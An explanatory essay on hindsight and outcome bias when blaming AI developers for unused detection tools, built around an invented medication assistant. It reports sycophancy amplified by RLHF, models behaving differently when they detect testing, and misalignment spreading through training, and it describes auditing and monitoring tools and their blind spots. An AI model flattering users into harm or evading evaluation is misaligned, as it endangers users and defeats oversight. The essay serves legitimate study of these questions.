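# Hindsight bias in blaming AI developers for detection tools they did not use

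## The judgment made after an AI causes harm

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. AI developers can choose among many tools for inspecting a model before release, but the tools are unreliable and each takes time and money to run. So after a model causes harm, someone can often point to a tool the developer did not use and claim that it would have caught the problem. Anyone who judges the developer at that stage, whether a juror, judge, regulator, investigator or critic, knows that harm followed and what sort of fault to look for, but the developer knew neither before release.

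Suppose a company releases a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines, after it does well on a large set of ordinary test questions. The engineers could also have run an auditing tool that checks the model's internal activity for signs of hidden tendencies, but they didn't because the tool misses many problems and often flags models that have none. Some months later, several users end up in hospital. Each had told the assistant that they felt fine and wanted to stop taking a prescribed drug, and the assistant had agreed. Nobody at the company intended or knew about this behavior. An investigator then runs the auditing tool, searching for signs that the model agrees with users about medicines, and finds them at once.

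The investigator's result is good evidence about the model but much weaker evidence about what the engineers would have found. They would have had to run the tool without knowing to look at agreement about medicines, and then decide whether to believe the result. The tool's error rates determine how much weaker the evidence is.

### How training produces a habit nobody chose

A disposition is a stable tendency of an AI model to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not anyone intended it. One example is the assistant's readiness to agree with people who want to quit their medicine. Dispositions come from training, not from engineers writing them in line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is first trained on a huge body of writing to continue text. Its developer then trains it further on feedback. Typically, people compare pairs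 of answers, the developer fits a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The trouble is that people sometimes prefer answers for bad reasons. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how feedback can strengthen it. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

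π(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π(y | x) is the answer's probability before this training, r is its reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Say that an answer agreeing with the user scores one point more than an answer correcting them. With β at 1, the odds of agreement over correction go up by a factor of about 2.7; with β at 3, by about 20. A modest tilt among the raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. The effect tends to be small where the model hardly ever endorsed the false belief to begin with, because the reweighting then has little to work on.

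Raters do seem to favor answers that match the user's views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which this match was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The engineers in the invented case need only have trained on ratings like these.

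A real and harmless example comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces how the company's GPT models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Nobody at the company had realised that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with creatures in them. OpenAI applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread to answers outside it. Riedl, a researcher who spoke to Northeastern University (2026) about the episode, explained that a model can satisfy a reward in a much narrower way than its makers intended. After users complained of an overfamiliar tone, staff counted certain words and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. By OpenAI's own account, this did not seem especially alarming at the time, though it looks more serious to someone who knows what happened next.

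Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a worse kind of spillover, in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A developer can't always protect itself by reading the training data. According to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model can pick up misbehaviour from number sequences that a misbehaving model produced, even after researchers remove the numbers with sinister associations.

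### What the detection tools look at

A detection tool is any method for finding a disposition before it does harm. The most familiar kind is the behavioural test, in which developers ask a model prepared questions and score its answers. Such a test can reveal only what its questions bring out. For example, a set of ordinary questions about doses and side effects may not include a user who says he is giving up his tablets. Testing is also difficult because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions.

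A language model produces each word using long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability tools are meant to turn these numbers into something a person can read. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features that a person may be able to name. A steering vector is a pattern that an auditor adds to the activations, for example to push the model towards honesty, so that the altered answer can be compared with the normal one. An activation oracle describes the activations in ordinary language. With each tool, someone still has to decide which results are meaningful.

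An audit is a whole investigation in which the auditor (a person or another AI system) may use any of these methods. Sheshadri and colleagues define alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. An auditor may talk to the model at length, or write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. The second technique, called prefilling, can draw out things the model would otherwise not produce.

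A monitor checks the outputs or actions of a released model as they occur and flags or blocks suspicious ones. A monitor on the medication assistant might have stopped the first dangerous conversation, but only if somebody had thought to make it check for encouragement to stop taking a drug. Every tool above has a similar limitation, because its user must choose which questions, features or topics to examine, and that choice is hard when the possible faults are endless. The investigator in the invented case did not face this difficulty, because the harm had already shown what to look for.

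### Two biases that look alike

People who know how something turned out find it hard to recover how uncertain it once seemed. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, treat this difficulty as part of the bias. An assessor of the medication assistant shows hindsight bias if he concludes that the engineers should have foreseen the hospital admissions, when such harm looked unlikely given the information they had.

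Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when the estimate of its risk stays the same. An assessor shows this bias if she accepts that the risk looked small to the engineers but still thinks worse of their choice to skip the detection tool than she would have if no user had been harmed.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias often occur together, but they call for different corrections. Showing an assessor a reliable risk estimate made before the release might correct hindsight bias. It would not correct outcome bias in an assessor who already estimates the risk accurately.

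Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). The first form does not apply to a juror, who made no forecast about the medication assistant. But an engineer who once felt vaguely uneasy about the release may later recall that unease as a warning.

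Knowledge of the outcome is still useful. According to Roese and Vohs, it properly informs present actions and future plans, but it can lead to error when people use it to rate the skill of someone who decided without it. The company should repair its assistant and add cases of users who want to quit their medicine to its tests, but the need for these changes now does not establish that the company was careless before.

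Someone who thought the chance of harm was tiny, and then sees the harm, should suspect that the estimate was too low. This suspicion is not biased, because the outcome is evidence of how risky the model was. But whether the engineers acted reasonably depends on what they knew or should have known. What they should have known includes whatever a reasonable inquiry would have found. This risks circular reasoning, because the dispute is about whether a reasonable inquiry would have included this tool. Judging the decision to inquire like any other decision, by what the engineers could tell beforehand about the tool's cost and likely findings, avoids the circularity.

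### Breach, causation and the Hand formula

Negligence law, the part of civil law that deals with harm through carelessness, already has a vocabulary for this. Breach is a failure to take reasonable care, and a court judges it by what the defendant could have known at the time. Causation is the requirement that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. A claimant has to prove both, to a standard of more than 50% likelihood, as Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains. (Courts also require that the harm not be too remote from the careless act, which they call proximate cause.)

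In principle, the rule on breach excludes both biases. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, repeats a lawyer's example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Similarly, a company that skipped the same tool on a similar model, and was lucky, took the same care as the medication assistant's developer.

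The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of a US federal appeals court about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. The man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the evening before. A tug's crew, shifting other vessels, adjusted the mooring lines and cast off a line between two rows of barges; the barge broke adrift with five others, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down with her cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept a man aboard. He reasoned that the answer depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when

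B < P × L

Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer, and he put no numbers into it. He held that because barges were constantly moving in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require a man aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had some excuse for being away.

P must be the probability of harm before the harm occurred. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, makes this explicit by referring to the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm. Once a barge has sunk, people may easily see the sinking as inevitable. But if they raise P to 1, the test becomes B < L, and every precaution that costs less than the accident is required. That would include almost any auditing tool when the accident puts several patients in hospital.

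A tool that finds only some dispositions removes only part of P, so the formula should compare B with L multiplied by the drop in probability that the tool could be expected to bring. B includes the price of running the tool and the work of investigating its false alarms, which may also delay a release.

Hand's opinion is just as instructive on causation, though people cite it less for this. The barge broke adrift because of bad mooring, and the court found no ground for thinking that the tug's men would have listened to the absent bargee had he been there to protest. His absence therefore did not cause the collision. But had he been aboard after the collision, he would have gone below, found the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close by. So the Second Circuit let the owner recover its collision damages in full and made it bear a third of the damages from the sinking.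 The bargee's absence counted as a cause only where someone would have acted on his warning. Similarly, if a detection tool had flagged the medication assistant, the engineers would still have had to believe the alarm and find a remedy that worked.

According to Choi, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry practice is not a sure defence if the whole industry is lax. But a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. Many interpretability tools fall between commonly used techniques and cutting-edge research, and much of the argument over breach will be about where a particular tool falls.

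Abungu takes a harder line on developers. He argues that nobody forced them to build models they cannot read. They chose complex designs for accuracy and efficiency, so they should not be able to use the resulting opacity as a defence. To the reply that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability research, he answers that they treat it as secondary to performance. His argument has some force, but the more transparent designs he lists, such as simple decision trees, could hardly run a chat assistant, and the real alternative may have been to build no such product. The argument is also mainly about whether a developer owes a duty of care for harm of this general kind. A company's choice of an opaque design does not make a weak tool more likely to have found the fault, and on breach Abungu himself wants courts to keep examining the facts of each case.

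### Three questions about the unused tool

An assessor who says that the company "should have run the tool" may be judging whether it was unreasonable not to use it, whether it would have prevented this harm, or how much blame the company deserves. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The tool might have exposed the assistant's habit by luck, even though nothing known beforehand justified the cost of running it. In that case, the decision not to run it was a cause of the harm in the everyday sense, but not a breach. Alternatively, the tool might have been cheap and good enough that any careful company would have run it, yet it would have missed this particular habit. The company was then careless, but a claim for damages should fail because the carelessness made no difference.

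It is less clear how to judge the company in that last case. A court can dismiss a negligence claim for lack of causation, but a regulator or critic can still judge the company's conduct. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and injures no one owes no damages but may still get a ticket.

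## Calculating whether an unused tool would have prevented the harm

To say that an unused tool would have prevented a harm is to describe a release that never took place. In it, somebody runs the tool, notices a worrying result, persuades colleagues to take it seriously and repairs the model before it hurts anyone. If any of these steps fails, the harm happens anyway. The chance of prevention is therefore a product:

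chance of prevention = R × D × A × M

R is the probability that the developer runs the tool in time and on the right version of the model. D, the blind detection rate, is the probability that the tool reveals the disposition to people who do not know what they are looking for. A is the probability that someone acts on the alarm, and M is the probability that the remedy works. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the formula holds even when the steps depend on one another.

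Someone who knows about the harm will tend to set all four too high. An investigator has the released model in front of him, so he pictures the tool running on that version, which amounts to setting R to 1. But developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. If the company had audited the medication assistant in March, and the round of feedback that taught it to agree with users ran in May, the audit would have found little.

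The investigator also knows which result matters, so he sees the tool perform at its informed detection rate. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a classic psychology paper, found that telling people an outcome made it seem more likely and also changed which facts about the case they thought relevant. The change in relevance is especially awkward for interpretability tools. Such a tool may return hundreds of features, and much of the work of reading them lies in deciding which ones matter. An engineer might pass over a feature labelled "reassuring the user" that would look damning to anyone who had read the hospital reports. (Researchers have measured blind detection rates on models with planted dispositions, and a later section gives the figures.)

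The engineers might have ignored a true alarm, because they would have received it among false alarms that looked much the same, perhaps with a release date approaching. That is hard to imagine once we know the alarm was true. The remedy also seems obvious after the harm has shown exactly what went wrong. Before then, the tool might have shown only that the assistant was rather quick to agree with users. The engineers could have trained it to correct users about history and arithmetic and watched its scores improve, without changing how it responded to users about medicines.

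These exaggerations multiply. An assessor who overrates D, A and M by only a quarter each will almost double their product.

### The medication assistant in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that after the ordinary tests there was a 5% chance that the assistant had a disposition that would put users in hospital if uncorrected. The auditing tool has a blind detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The engineers act on half of the alarms, and their remedy works 80% of the time. R is 1 because the question is what would have happened if they had run the tool on the finished model.

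If 1,000 companies in this position all run the tool, and 50 of their models have the disposition, the tool flags 20 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 models without it. Only about 1 in 10 of the 210 alarms is genuine. The engineers can't yet tell which alarms are genuine, so they act on half of each kind, including 10 of the genuine ones, and the remedy works in 8 of those cases. The tool therefore prevents 8 of the 50 harms, a 16% chance of prevention (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8).

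The investigator knows what to look for, and with that knowledge the tool finds the disposition 90% of the time. Putting 90% into the formula instead of 40% gives a 36% chance of prevention. To get a 90% chance of prevention, he must also assume that the engineers would certainly have acted on the alarm and that their remedy would certainly have worked. People can make these assumptions without noticing, because "the tool would have caught it" sounds like "the tool would have prevented it". Only the 90% figure exceeds the 50% that a claimant needs on causation, so the outcome of the case would depend on the two extra assumptions.

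Deciding whether the company breached its duty requires a different calculation. Suppose the harm costs $100m, running the tool costs $0.3m, and each alarm the engineers act on costs another $2m in investigation and delay. The expected benefit of the tool is 5% × 16% × $100m, or $0.8m. The engineers have a 10.5% chance of getting an alarm and acting on it, which adds $0.21m to the cost of running the tool, for a total burden of $0.51m. The company fails the Hand test because it declined to spend an expected $0.51m to prevent an expected $0.8m in harm.

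So it was unreasonable to leave the tool out, but there is an 84% chance that the harm would have happened anyway. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady, 2013) gives a similar case, in which a child jumps out from behind a bush directly in front of a speeding car. The driver was careless, but a court would usually not hold him liable, because a driver going at a reasonable speed would have hit the child too.

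If the loss is $50m instead, the tool's expected benefit falls to $0.4m, which is less than the burden, so leaving it out was reasonable. Leaving it out becomes unreasonable when the loss exceeds about $64m. An assessor influenced by hindsight would never notice this threshold, because he treats the disposition as certain and puts the chance of prevention at 90%. He therefore values the tool at $45m, more than a hundred times what it was worth to the engineers before the release.

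The engineers' habit of ignoring half of their alarms deserves some suspicion, because it helps the company on both breach and causation. In *Carroll Towing* a tug's crew would not have listened to the bargee, whereas here the company would be pleading its own inattention. By these numbers a careful company would act on every alarm. A flagged model has a 9.5% chance of having the disposition, so even with a loss of $50m, acting on an alarm saves about $3.8m on average and costs $2m. An assessor who holds the company to this standard will value the tool at $0.8m against a burden of $0.72m, which makes leaving it out unreasonable, though only just. The chance of prevention rises only to 32%, so the claim still fails on causation.

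Legal economists disagree about how far to separate the negligence and causation inquiries. Hylton (2015), in *Information and Causation in Tort Law*, argues that when causation is in doubt, the Hand test should include the probability of a causal intervention. The calculations above do this by reducing the tool's value to account for the chance that nobody acts or that the remedy fails. Hylton and Zhou (2020), in *Causation and Incentives with Updating Courts*, model courts that estimate the probability of an intervening factor from the evidence while judging negligence.

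That is riskier, because the evidence may include facts that nobody had beforehand. Miller (2020) replies in *Causation and Incentives in Updating Courts* that courts can decide fault from the probabilities before the event and then decide causation separately. In one of his examples, a barge carried no lifebuoy. The court did not challenge the jury's finding that this was negligent, but it argued that a lifebuoy would probably have made no difference, because nobody aboard was an experienced sailor who knew how to use one. Miller adds that nothing suggests the court would have answered the causation question differently if lifebuoys had been cheaper.

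Miller also doubts that there is always an answer to what would have happened. If a precaution works only in light wind and nobody measured the wind, an answer exists but the court does not know it. In other cases, he suggests, failing to take the precaution is like never rolling the dice, and the only fact to know is the probability that it would have worked.

An unused detection tool seems to involve both situations. If the company kept a copy of the released assistant, someone can give it to engineers who have never heard of the case and see whether they find the disposition. But there may be no answer beyond the 50% to whether a particular team would have believed the alarm in a particular week. A later section covers the separate question of what a court owes users who lost only a 16% chance of rescue.

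### Whether there was a disposition to find

The investigator in the invented case found that the model had a habit of giving dangerous advice, but the hospital admissions alone would not have proved it. A model that generates its words partly at random will occasionally give a terrible answer that it would hardly ever repeat. If users mention quitting a medicine in 500,000 conversations, and the assistant wrongly agrees in one out of every 100,000, about five people get dangerous advice from a model with no real habit of giving it. In that case, a tool that looks for habits would have found nothing.

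Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes the general version of this argument about misalignment, the failure of an AI system to behave as people intend. Harmful outcomes cannot establish misalignment by themselves, because an aligned system can also cause harm by accident or through events outside the model. A misaligned system may also happen to cause no harm.

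Großmann also distrusts the word "unintended". Nobody can observe intentions directly, and an intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or a result the user would have endorsed. Unless someone settles which of these counts before the outcome is known, critics can call almost any harm unintended. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in the year 2000. Given what people knew then, this might reasonably have counted as aligned behaviour. If Transformers later did severe damage to society, anyone who judged purely by consequences would have to relabel the system as misaligned. He compares this to reasoning from hindsight in negligence law, and wants people to judge alignment, like negligence, against a standard fixed in advance.

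Such a standard would be easy to write for the medication assistant. Suppose that before release, the company's own guidelines prohibited the assistant from ever encouraging anyone to stop a prescribed drug. The investigator can then test the saved model on hundreds of versions of the harmful conversations. If the model agrees with the user in 60% of them, it has the disposition, but if it almost never agrees, the harm was closer to an accident.

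The auditing tool gives weaker evidence on this than it may seem. If the investigator starts out undecided, at 50%, and his informed search finds signs of the disposition, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20% should leave him about 82% sure it is there. But the 20% rate is for people who weren't looking for anything specific. Someone searching for one particular fault will probably mistake harmless features for signs of it more often, and if his own false alarm rate is 60%, the finding should leave him only 60% sure. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether he would have found the same signs in an assistant that had harmed nobody.

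The calculation should include any remaining doubt about what caused the harm. If there is an 82% chance that a disposition caused it, and the tool would have had a 16% chance of preventing it in that case, then the chance that the tool would have prevented this harm is about 13%.

### Choosing the tool after the harm

Critics usually pick the unused tool after something has gone wrong, from everything the developer could have tried, and this makes the tool look better than it was. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the company left ten tools unused, each with an independent 15% chance of revealing the disposition. The chance that all ten would have missed it is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. In the other 80% of cases, at least one tool would have revealed it, and a critic can truthfully say afterwards that this tool would have caught the problem. But an engineer who picked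 one of the ten before the release would have had only a 15% chance of catching it.

Real tools are not fully independent. If all ten analysed the same activations in much the same way, they would tend to succeed and fail together, and the 80% chance would fall towards 15%. But the critic probably tries each tool already knowing what to look for, which makes a success more likely than calculated here.

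If the company had run all ten tools, and if each had a 20% false alarm rate with independent errors, at least one would have flagged a sound model about 89% of the time. The engineers would therefore have learned almost nothing from an alarm from at least one tool. They could have investigated only when several tools agreed, but they would then have missed any disposition that only one tool can find, which is the kind the critic is now pointing to.

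Picking the tool afterwards distorts judgments of breach more than judgments of causation. If the tool would have revealed the disposition to engineers who did not already know about it, running it would have given them a real chance to avert the harm, no matter how the critic found the tool. But the engineers could not have known that this tool was a better use of their money than the other nine.

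An unused tool is also likely to perform worse than advertised on the dispositions that go on to cause harm. Developers try to fix whatever their ordinary tests reveal, so these dispositions are mostly ones that those tests missed, and they tend to be hard to find by any method. Suppose half of all dispositions are easy to find and half are hard. Ordinary tests catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, while the auditing tool catches 80% and 10%. The tool's detection rate over all dispositions is then 45%.

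Out of 100 dispositions, however, the ordinary tests miss only 5 easy ones and 40 hard ones. The tool would find 4 of each, which is 8 out of 45, or about 18%. This lower figure is the relevant one for a model that has already passed its tests.

The difference can reverse a verdict. If the 40% blind detection rate in the medication case came from trials on dispositions of every kind, it was too high for an assistant that had already done well on ordinary questions. If the rate is 18% instead and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of prevention drops from 16% to about 7%. Even with a loss of $100m, the tool's expected benefit is then about $0.36m, which is less than the burden of about $0.5m, so leaving it out was reasonable.

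This correction applies only to the extent that the same dispositions are hard for both methods to detect. A tool that reads activations might easily find something that no list of questions would reveal. If it caught 45% of the easy dispositions and 45% of the hard ones, its detection rate would stay at 45% however many tests the model had passed. A developer therefore has more reason to buy a tool that misses different dispositions from its existing tests than one that merely has a good average detection rate.

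### What an assessor may learn from the outcome

Knowing the outcome can lead to error, but it can also be good evidence of whether a decision was bad. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues this from the fact that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. In its example, half of 200 decisions are good and half are bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Someone who knows nothing else about a decision should think it 50% likely to be bad. If she learns that it turned out badly, she should raise this to 75%, because 75 of the 100 bad outcomes came from bad decisions.

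This kind of inference works best on facts that the decision-maker knew and the assessor does not. The essay discusses a lawsuit over a police officer who shot a driver. The officer said that the man had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon, but the man turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the court held that the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought that it could help the jury decide what sort of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters seem to be right, because an unarmed man is less likely to make a movement that looks like reaching for a gun.

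The medication company's engineers might likewise say that their tests had shown nothing worrying. Suppose that 1 company in 20 sees a clear warning and releases its model anyway, and that half of these models have the dangerous disposition, compared with 5% of other companies' models. After the harm, the chance that this company ignored a warning rises from 5% to about 34%, so an assessor should ask for the test records. But if complete records show no warning, the suspicion should largely disappear. *Hindsight Evidence* states that an outcome is most useful where better evidence is missing.

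*Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, by Hedden, offers a bolder defence. Hedden agrees that an assessor can use an outcome to infer something about what evidence the decision-maker had. He adds that she can also use it to learn what that evidence supported, even if she has all of it in front of her. In one of his examples, an analyst has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. Depending on how he writes it, the data give an exposed person either a 99.9% or a 0.1% chance of cancer, and he considers the two versions equally likely to be correct. If he then learns that an exposed person did get the cancer, he should become almost certain that 99.9% was right. He now understands the same data better. Hedden warns that if hindsight often improves people's judgment of earlier evidence in this way, efforts to remove it from the courtroom may make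 verdicts less accurate.

He seems right about evidence, but negligence also depends on how hard the evidence was to interpret. In another of his examples, someone has a set of true premises that entail either a statement or its opposite, but only a top mathematician could work out which. On learning that the statement is true, that person should conclude that the premises entailed it all along, but nobody would call them careless for not working it out. Similarly, the hospital admissions may show that some pattern in the assistant's test results was a sign of danger, without showing that an ordinary competent engineer would have recognised it.

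Hedden thinks his argument also applies to what people would actually have believed, since their confidence usually follows their evidence at least roughly. It probably does so least closely when the evidence is difficult, as most interpretability results are. He also accepts that people can update too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

When the risk of a decision is already known, the outcome is not evidence of whether the decision was prudent. *Hindsight Evidence* describes a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. Everybody knows he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so a court can't use the result to judge whether the bet was prudent. Similarly, an assessor may accept that the medication assistant carried a 5% risk and that the engineers knew it. She still has to decide whether they should have spent $0.51m to reduce that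 risk, and she can't use the hospital admissions to decide. If she judges the engineers more harshly because of the admissions, she is showing outcome bias.

The essay also discusses an example from the legal scholars Kelman, Fallas and Folger, in which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that turns out dry. They think the dry day should not count against him. According to the essay, they are right if the court knows that the weather behaved in a way no meteorologist could have understood, but otherwise the dry day may be some evidence of a poor forecast.

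Kelman, Fallas and Folger divide hindsight bias into three judgments that people tend to confuse. Someone who hears about the hospital admissions may raise her estimate of how risky the assistant was before its release, believe she would have given this higher estimate at the time, and conclude that engineers who gave a lower one were unreasonable. Raising the estimate is often rational, but her belief that she would have known all along is not evidence about the company. She can call the engineers unreasonable only if they had, or could reasonably have obtained, the information behind the higher estimate.

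Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that 1% or 9% of assistants of this type have the dangerous disposition, so her average estimate is 5%. The harm is nine times as probable if the higher figure is correct. Once she learns that the harm occurred, she should therefore be 90% confident in that figure and raise her estimate of the risk to 8.2%. With a loss of $50m, the tool is then worth about $0.66m against a burden of about $0.52m, so an omission that was reasonable at 5% becomes unreasonable. She is entitled to this conclusion if the true rate was in the company's own files. But if nobody could have known the rate, the engineers were right to work with 5%, and she must use the same figure when she judges them.

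She has more freedom when judging causation. Whether the tool would have worked is a factual question, so she may use anything learned since the release to answer it. But she must not assume that the engineers in the imagined release knew what she knows, because they would still have been searching without knowing what to look for.

Even a perfectly rational use of outcomes can have awkward effects, as Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, a preliminary draft, shows with a model of a court that cannot observe directly how careful a defendant was. Let x be the defendant's true level of care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The court has only an estimate of x, which may be too high or too low. If it takes the accident into account, it gives each possible level of care a weight of

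f(estimate − x) × p(x)

where f describes how likely errors of each size are. Low levels of care make accidents more probable, so they gain weight, and the court concludes on average that people who had accidents were less careful than they really were.

Pelled's formulas show how large this effect can be. Suppose the court's estimate of the defendant's care can be off by up to half the legal standard in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If doubling one's care halves the probability of an accident, the court will find against anyone who does not appear to have exceeded the standard by at least 12%. If doubling care cuts the probability to a quarter, the margin grows to about 21%, because the more effective a precaution is, the more strongly an accident suggests that the defendant did not take it.

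In the extreme case, an oil refinery has a 0.1% chance of exploding with proper care and a 20% chance without it. Other evidence suggests a 90% chance that the company took proper care, so the odds of negligence start at 1 to 9. The refinery then explodes. An explosion is 200 times as likely if the company was negligent, so the odds become 200 to 9, and the probability of negligence rises from 10% to 96%.

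Harm is much weaker evidence that a detection tool was skipped when the tool had a low chance of preventing it. In the medication case, the harm is only about 1.2 times as likely without the tool as with it. Suppose the release records had gone missing and an assessor thought there was a 10% chance that the engineers had skipped the tool. The hospital admissions should raise that estimate to about 12%. The low chance of prevention also makes it hard to blame the harm on skipping the tool. In the case described here, everyone agrees that the company did not run the tool, so there is no need to infer it from the harm.

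Pelled focuses mainly on how such reasoning affects people's incentives. Someone who knows that a court may misjudge her care has a motive to take extra precautions to escape liability, but also a motive to take too few, because the court may let her off when she was at fault. In his model, the first motive is stronger when precautions have little effect, and courts that update on the accident make the excess worse. When precautions are very effective, people tend to take too few, and updating corrects this. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* similarly argues that outcome evidence can skew a court's perception even if using it is rational.

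If many detection tools are weak precautions, courts that infer carelessness from every harm could lead developers to buy these tools mainly to show that they used them. Each extra tool would produce its own false alarms, and buying it would help the company in a later lawsuit more than it would help the people who rely on its assistant.

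## Experiments on judging negligence when the outcome is known

A perfectly rational assessor would let the harm change her estimate of the risk by exactly as much as the evidence supports. Psychologists have studied how people depart from this standard for fifty years. They usually give several groups the same account of a decision, tell only some groups the outcome, and compare the answers.

### How likely an event seems afterwards

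Fischhoff gave Israeli students passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while four others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as fact. Only one outcome was real, so most of these sentences were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

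Students who had not read how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who believed the reported outcome had happened judged it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

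A shift of that size could change the result in the medication case. Doubling the odds raises a 5% risk to about 9.5%, which is more than enough to make leaving out the tool look careless when the loss is $50m.

Raising the estimate is not necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff pointed out that nobody can say what the right probability was for a single war, and that readers may have learned something from its result. His later experiments are better evidence of error. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates of its probability were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. Another 94 students guessed how people who had never learned the outcome would have answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. An assessor has to make the same kind of guess when she decides how the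 risk looked to the engineers before release.

Someone judging negligence also has to guess which clues the developers would have noticed. One sentence in Fischhoff's war passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while students who had read no outcome rated it at 4.3. When Fischhoff told students to disregard the victory, they still believed they would have seen the sentence's importance without knowing who won.

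Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the bias in 2021 among 890 people, but Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find it in studies that also looked at depressive symptoms. The average effect in the successful replication was 0.60 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means about 73% of people who know an outcome rate it as more probable than the average person who doesn't. The figure in Fischhoff's first experiment was just over 70%. The two failures leave the size of the bias uncertain, but it has appeared in too many other settings to be explained by the passages he used.

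People who don't notice how much an event has taught them also tend to underestimate how much they still have to learn. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this as a form of overconfidence. A company that decides the hospital admissions were predictable may wrongly expect to predict the next fault.

### How good a decision seems afterwards

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the risk in order to isolate outcome bias. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the 8%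 risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new from his death about how wise the decision had been.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* records the replication as a success.

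Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, with 41 students, involved an imperfect test that a physician could choose to skip. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Of 1,000 women like her, 50 have the cancer. The X-ray flags 40 of them and 190 of the others, so a woman with a positive result has about a 17% chance of cancer. The physician should skip the X-ray because no result could raise the probability to 20%, and the test has its own cost and danger.

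On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated skipping the X-ray at −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she turned out to have cancer. When a physician ordered the X-ray and it came back negative, the students rated that decision much higher, at 16.8 if she was healthy and 11.2 even if the X-ray had missed a cancer.

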